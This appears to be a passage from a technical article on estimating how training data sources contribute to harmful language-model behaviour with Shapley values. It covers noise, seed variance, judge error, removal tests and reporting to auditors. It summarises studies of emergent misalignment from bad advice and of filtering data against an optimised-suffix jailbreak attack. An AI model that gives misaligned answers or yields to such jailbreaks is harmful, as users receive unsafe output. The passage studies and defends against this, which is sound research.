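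Noise makes the squared gap too large on average, so we subtract the squared standard error before using the rule. An observed gap of 0.005 then implies a bias of about 0.0045. Adding the observed gap to the substitute's value removes the bias but introduces the standard error of 0.0021, so this correction helps only if the bias is larger than 0.0021. Regression MSR's residual step can correct all players at once using the same runs.

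In-Run Data Shapley doesn't predict the utilities of retrained coalitions, so a developer can't do step 3 and can only compare its total for the suspect with the average real contribution, at the larger standard error of 0.0073. A random check of any substitute can miss rare failures, as a small pilot can.

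## When are the estimates good enough for a safety decision?

A developer might use Shapley values to choose which data to remove after a model misbehaves, to clear a data source as harmless, or to tell an auditor what caused the misbehaviour. Each use requires different things from an estimate. If utility is the rate of harmful answers, a positive value means the source raises that rate.

| Decision | What must be right | Worse error |
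|---|---|---|
| Remove the data blamed for a behaviour | Rank, at the top of the list | Missing harmful data and thinking the problem solved |
| Clear a source as harmless | Sign, or an upper limit on the harm | Clearing a harmful source |
| Report a cause to an auditor | Size, compared with other causes | Blaming the wrong source |

A developer choosing data to remove can accept some false alarms, because a large dataset can usually lose a few harmless examples and retraining shows whether the removal worked. Clearing a source is more demanding, because the upper end of the estimate's interval must lie below the harm the developer is willing to accept. An estimate near zero is not enough if its interval is wide. An auditor needs to know how much harm each supplier's data causes, because a supplier responsible for 1.5 points of a 2% harm rate calls for a different response from one responsible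 for 0.1. Whether it is worse to remove harmless data or keep harmful data is a judgement that can change with the case. For example, mistakenly removing a hospital's only records of a rare disease would be a serious loss.

### Why rare behaviours are hard to value

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and a developer tests it on 1,000 prompts. The standard error of the measured rate is

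$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}}\approx0.0044$$

or 0.44 percentage points. The difference between two such models, tested on separate prompts, has a standard error of 0.63 points before any variation between seeds. One comparison therefore can't reveal a source that adds half a point.

Changing the training seed can substantially change a model's safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their training seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model trained on the Dolly instruction data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04.

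For the 2% behaviour, suppose seeds add a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Together with the measurement error, each score then has a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. With 20 sources and 100 KernelSHAP runs, this noise gives each Shapley value a standard error of 0.19 points. A source worth a full point would be about five standard errors from zero, so 100 runs may be enough to find a dominant source.

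Clearing a source takes far more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a source adds less than 0.1 points, with an 80% chance of success if its true value is zero, requires a standard error of about 0.04 points. That takes roughly 2,300 runs, and sampling error would increase both figures. Testing each model on 10,000 prompts cuts the measurement error to 0.14 points, but more prompts can't reduce the 0.6 points from seeds.

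Comparing more players produces more false alarms. If 100 sources are all harmless and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest estimate will average about 0.5 points, a quarter of the entire harm rate. The source at the top of a list tends to look worse than it is, so a fair estimate of its effect requires new runs that were not used to select it.

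### Does a high value mean that removal will help?

The main objection to using Shapley values to decide which data to remove is that they average over coalitions very unlike the real training set. Suppose two of 20 sources contain harmful data, and together they raise the harm rate by two points. If either source alone is enough to cause the whole increase, each has a Shapley value of one point, and removing only one of them changes nothing. If the behaviour requires both sources, each also has a value of one point, but removing either eliminates the increase. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to determine whether removing one source is enough.

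Leave-one-out values predict the effect of removing one source, but in the first case they would be zero for both sources because the sources are redundant, and the developer would identify neither as a cause. Shapley values are therefore better for finding possible causes when some may be redundant, while retraining is better for deciding what to do about them.

Tian and colleagues make the objection precise with a property they call Shapley-informativeness. A utility has this property at a given subset size if some function of the sum of a random subset's Shapley values predicts that subset's utility to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Test accuracy often lacks this property because subsets with the same sum can differ widely in accuracy.

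Whether a model gets a single test item right is easier to predict. Tian and colleagues assume that no training example helps the model on that item in some coalitions and hurts it in others. Under this assumption, they prove that a threshold on a subset's total value separates, with high probability, the subsets whose models get the item right from those whose models get it wrong. Their method, NASH, combines the separate values for each item. It selected better training sets than ordinary Data Shapley in tests that included logistic regression, BERT and Llama-2-7B.

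Data Shapley itself did better when Tian and colleagues added more wrong labels, because mislabeled examples do harm in almost any training set. According to Tian and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in a paper on data selection, that Data Shapley works well on data of mixed quality, and Chi and colleagues (2025) showed that it works when utility is close to additive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the method beats random selection.

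Examples planted to do harm resemble the favourable case. Examples that do harm only in combination can also satisfy the consistency assumption, but a developer can't tell from their values how high the total must be before the harmful behaviour appears. In the two-source example, it appears at a total of one point if either source is enough, and at two points if both are needed. A developer could adapt the idea behind NASH by keeping separate values for each harmful prompt and choosing a removal set that covers all the prompts, but Tian and colleagues tested selecting data for model performance, not removing harmful behaviour.

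### The test prompts and the judge

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that values also depend on the quality of the validation set, the items used to compute utility. They added random noise to those items' features and recomputed nearest-neighbour Shapley values. On both synthetic and real data, the values moved towards zero and fewer were positive. The noise changes which training points are closest to each item, so credit spreads over more points or cancels out.

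They propose a correction that restores the original spread and the original share of positive values. But it takes both figures from a valuation on the clean validation set, so anyone who can compute the correction this way already has the clean values. They tested only nearest-neighbour values, so the effect may differ in size for a language model.

When utility is a harm rate, an imperfect judge has a similar effect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.01 plus 0.79 times the true rate, so by linearity every Shapley value shrinks to 79% of its true size. Signs and ranks stay the same if the judge's error rates are the same for every coalition. But if training on a source gives the model a style in which the judge misses more harmful answers, the source can appear to make the model safer.

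### What studies of unsafe training data found

Most recent studies score training examples with gradients, internal activations or classifiers instead of retraining on many coalitions. They show how well attribution supports decisions about data, but they don't test the accuracy of Shapley estimators.

Some studies measure only how well a method detects harmful examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. When they added safe look-alikes, such as refusals of harmful requests, attribution methods performed substantially worse. They also found that simple classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution methods.

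*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) avoids training by placing a record in the model's prompt and measuring how the probability of a target answer changes. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those of a fuller in-context method. Both methods are training-free approximations, so their agreement provides little evidence of what removing a record from the training data would do.

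In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) also retrained models after filtering. They hid either 97 unsafe examples from one collection or 65 from another in a training set of over 41,000, and report that filtering made the retrained models safer. But they measured safety on only 30 prompts for the first collection and 20 for the second, so one answer changes the result by 3.3 or 5 percentage points.

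Detecting more bad data doesn't always produce a safer model. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on risky financial advice causes *emergent misalignment*, where a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They removed 6,000 documents by several methods and retrained the model.

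| Method of removal | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (approximate influence functions) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad documents than the activation method did but left twice the rate of misaligned answers. It lowered that rate from 18.7% to 12.2%, which was only slightly better than random removal. Without the random comparison, the drop would have looked like a success for attribution.

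Rosser and Lee had much less success on ordinary instruction data. They studied seven behaviours of an OLMo 3 model trained on 25,000 examples and removed the top 10% or 25% of examples for each behaviour. This mostly worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusals of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

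Training on coding problems alone still produced, to some degree, all the behaviours except refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had mostly acquired them before this stage, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, nearly every coalition would produce them. Thousands of players would share the credit, and removing any small group of players would have little effect.

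The most thorough treatment of seeds is in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026). They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. For each condition they trained 12 models, combining four initialisations with three data orders. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each model gave 440 test answers. If those answers are independent, the standard error from measurement is about 2.4 percentage points for one model's rate and 0.7 for the average of 12.

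In the same study, low-ranked examples were less harmful than the others but still harmful, so a low rank doesn't show that an example is safe. The original model gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. Training it on just 5% of the bad advice, even when selected for low influence, raised that to around 20%.

Influence scores from different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging the scores from several trained models would reduce this variation, and Vary and colleagues show how to predict the benefit from as few as two models. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice, so a cause identified in one model may not be the main cause in another.

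A proxy model can still work for choosing which training examples to remove. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to score all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction dataset. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three larger models with three seeds each. They tested these models with an attack that adds an optimised string to harmful requests.

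| Model | Full dataset | Filtered by gradients | Filtered by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The attack used the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, so three seeds give 300 attempts per condition. If the attempts were independent, each difference from the full dataset would have a standard error of about 4 points. The falls of 10.7, 8 and 7 points would then be 2.7, 2.1 and 1.7 standard errors. The evidence for any one model is modest, but the rate fell for all three, and gradient filtering beat random removal in every case.

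The total effect of naturally occurring harmful data can be small. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on OpenAssistant conversations written by volunteers, and its "evil" score rose only from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their best filter kept the safest 5% of the data and lowered the score to 0.8 without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. Dividing a total increase of 1.8 points among thousands of conversations would require extremely precise estimates of each conversation's share.

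Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a larger effect. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut the harmful responses by 63%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair with an answer from the worst four cut the harmful responses by 84%. But each of the four ranking methods identified a different set of four models, so an auditor who asked which models were responsible would have received four different answers. A developer who wanted only to reduce the harm could still test removing each set and choose the one that worked best.

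### Testing a removal

Retraining can settle whether removing the flagged data helps. The test recommended below is based on these results and standard statistics, and is similar to the one Paulo and colleagues used.

1. Before training, fix the flagged set, the measure of harm and the number of runs.
2. Remove the flagged data and train several models with new seeds.
3. Train the same number of models after removing random data of equal size, with a new random set for each run.
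4. Test every model on new prompts that played no part in the valuation, and compare the two average harm rates.

The random arm controls for the effect of having less data. If the developer could have used an ordinary content filter instead, a third arm should remove the data that the filter ranks highest.

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per arm is approximately

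$$R=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference in harm rates, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of a single run's measured rate in the two arms. Suppose the rate is 2% after random removal and 1% after removing the flagged data, seeds have a standard deviation of 0.6 points in both arms, and each model answers its own 1,000 prompts. In squared points, the variances are 0.6² + 0.44² = 0.55 and 0.6² + 0.31² = 0.46. The formula gives about eight runs, and allowing for the unknown variance with a t-test raises this to nine, or 18 in total.

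| Change to the example | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| 10,000 prompts per model | 7 |
| Seed standard deviation of 1.2 points | 26 |
| Fall from 2% to 1.5% | 35 |

With three runs per arm, the test would detect the fall from 2% to 1% only about a quarter of the time, so a developer who saw no significant difference would learn very little. If all the models answer the same prompts, the result applies to those prompts, and more runs don't reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

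A successful test shows that the flagged set as a whole contributed to the harm, but not that every example in it did. If a test of one source fails, another source may still cause the same behaviour. When several sources have high values, the developer should therefore also remove them together.

To clear a source, the developer instead has to rule out a harmful effect above some limit. In the example, if the source is harmless, about 28 runs per arm give an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.5 points with 95% confidence. Even then, a harmful source would pass if another source in the dataset had the same effect. Repeating the test without the other suspects would guard against this.

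### What to tell an auditor

An auditor can't judge a Shapley value without knowing how the developer obtained it. A useful report would state:

- the target, such as the value for expected utility or for one released model, and the weights if it isn't a Shapley value
- the players, the test prompts, the judge's error rates and the utility assigned to the empty coalition
- the estimator, the number of training runs and whether each had a fresh seed
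- the sampling error and the error from training noise, separately
- the number of players compared and how the intervals allow for it
- the result of the removal test, with the number of runs and the interval for the difference.

For instance, a developer might report that a source has a value of 1.1 points, with standard errors of 0.10 from sampling and 0.19 from noise. The developer might also report that removing the source lowered the harm rate by 0.9 points more than random removal did, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.6. The value and the removal effect measure different things, so they needn't agree.

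The report should also separate tested causes from patterns noticed afterwards. Reddy and colleagues found that the examples they removed often contained failed code executions or arithmetic told as a story, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They propose removing only the mathematics examples that contain error messages, then retraining, which would test one of the patterns directly.

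Fu and colleagues warn that publishing an individual record's value can reveal whether a person's data was in the training set and whether it was unusual. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the published values, but the noise it requires can hide the differences an auditor wants to see. Giving the auditor confidential access to individual values, and publishing values only for large sources, would reduce the privacy risk without adding that noise.
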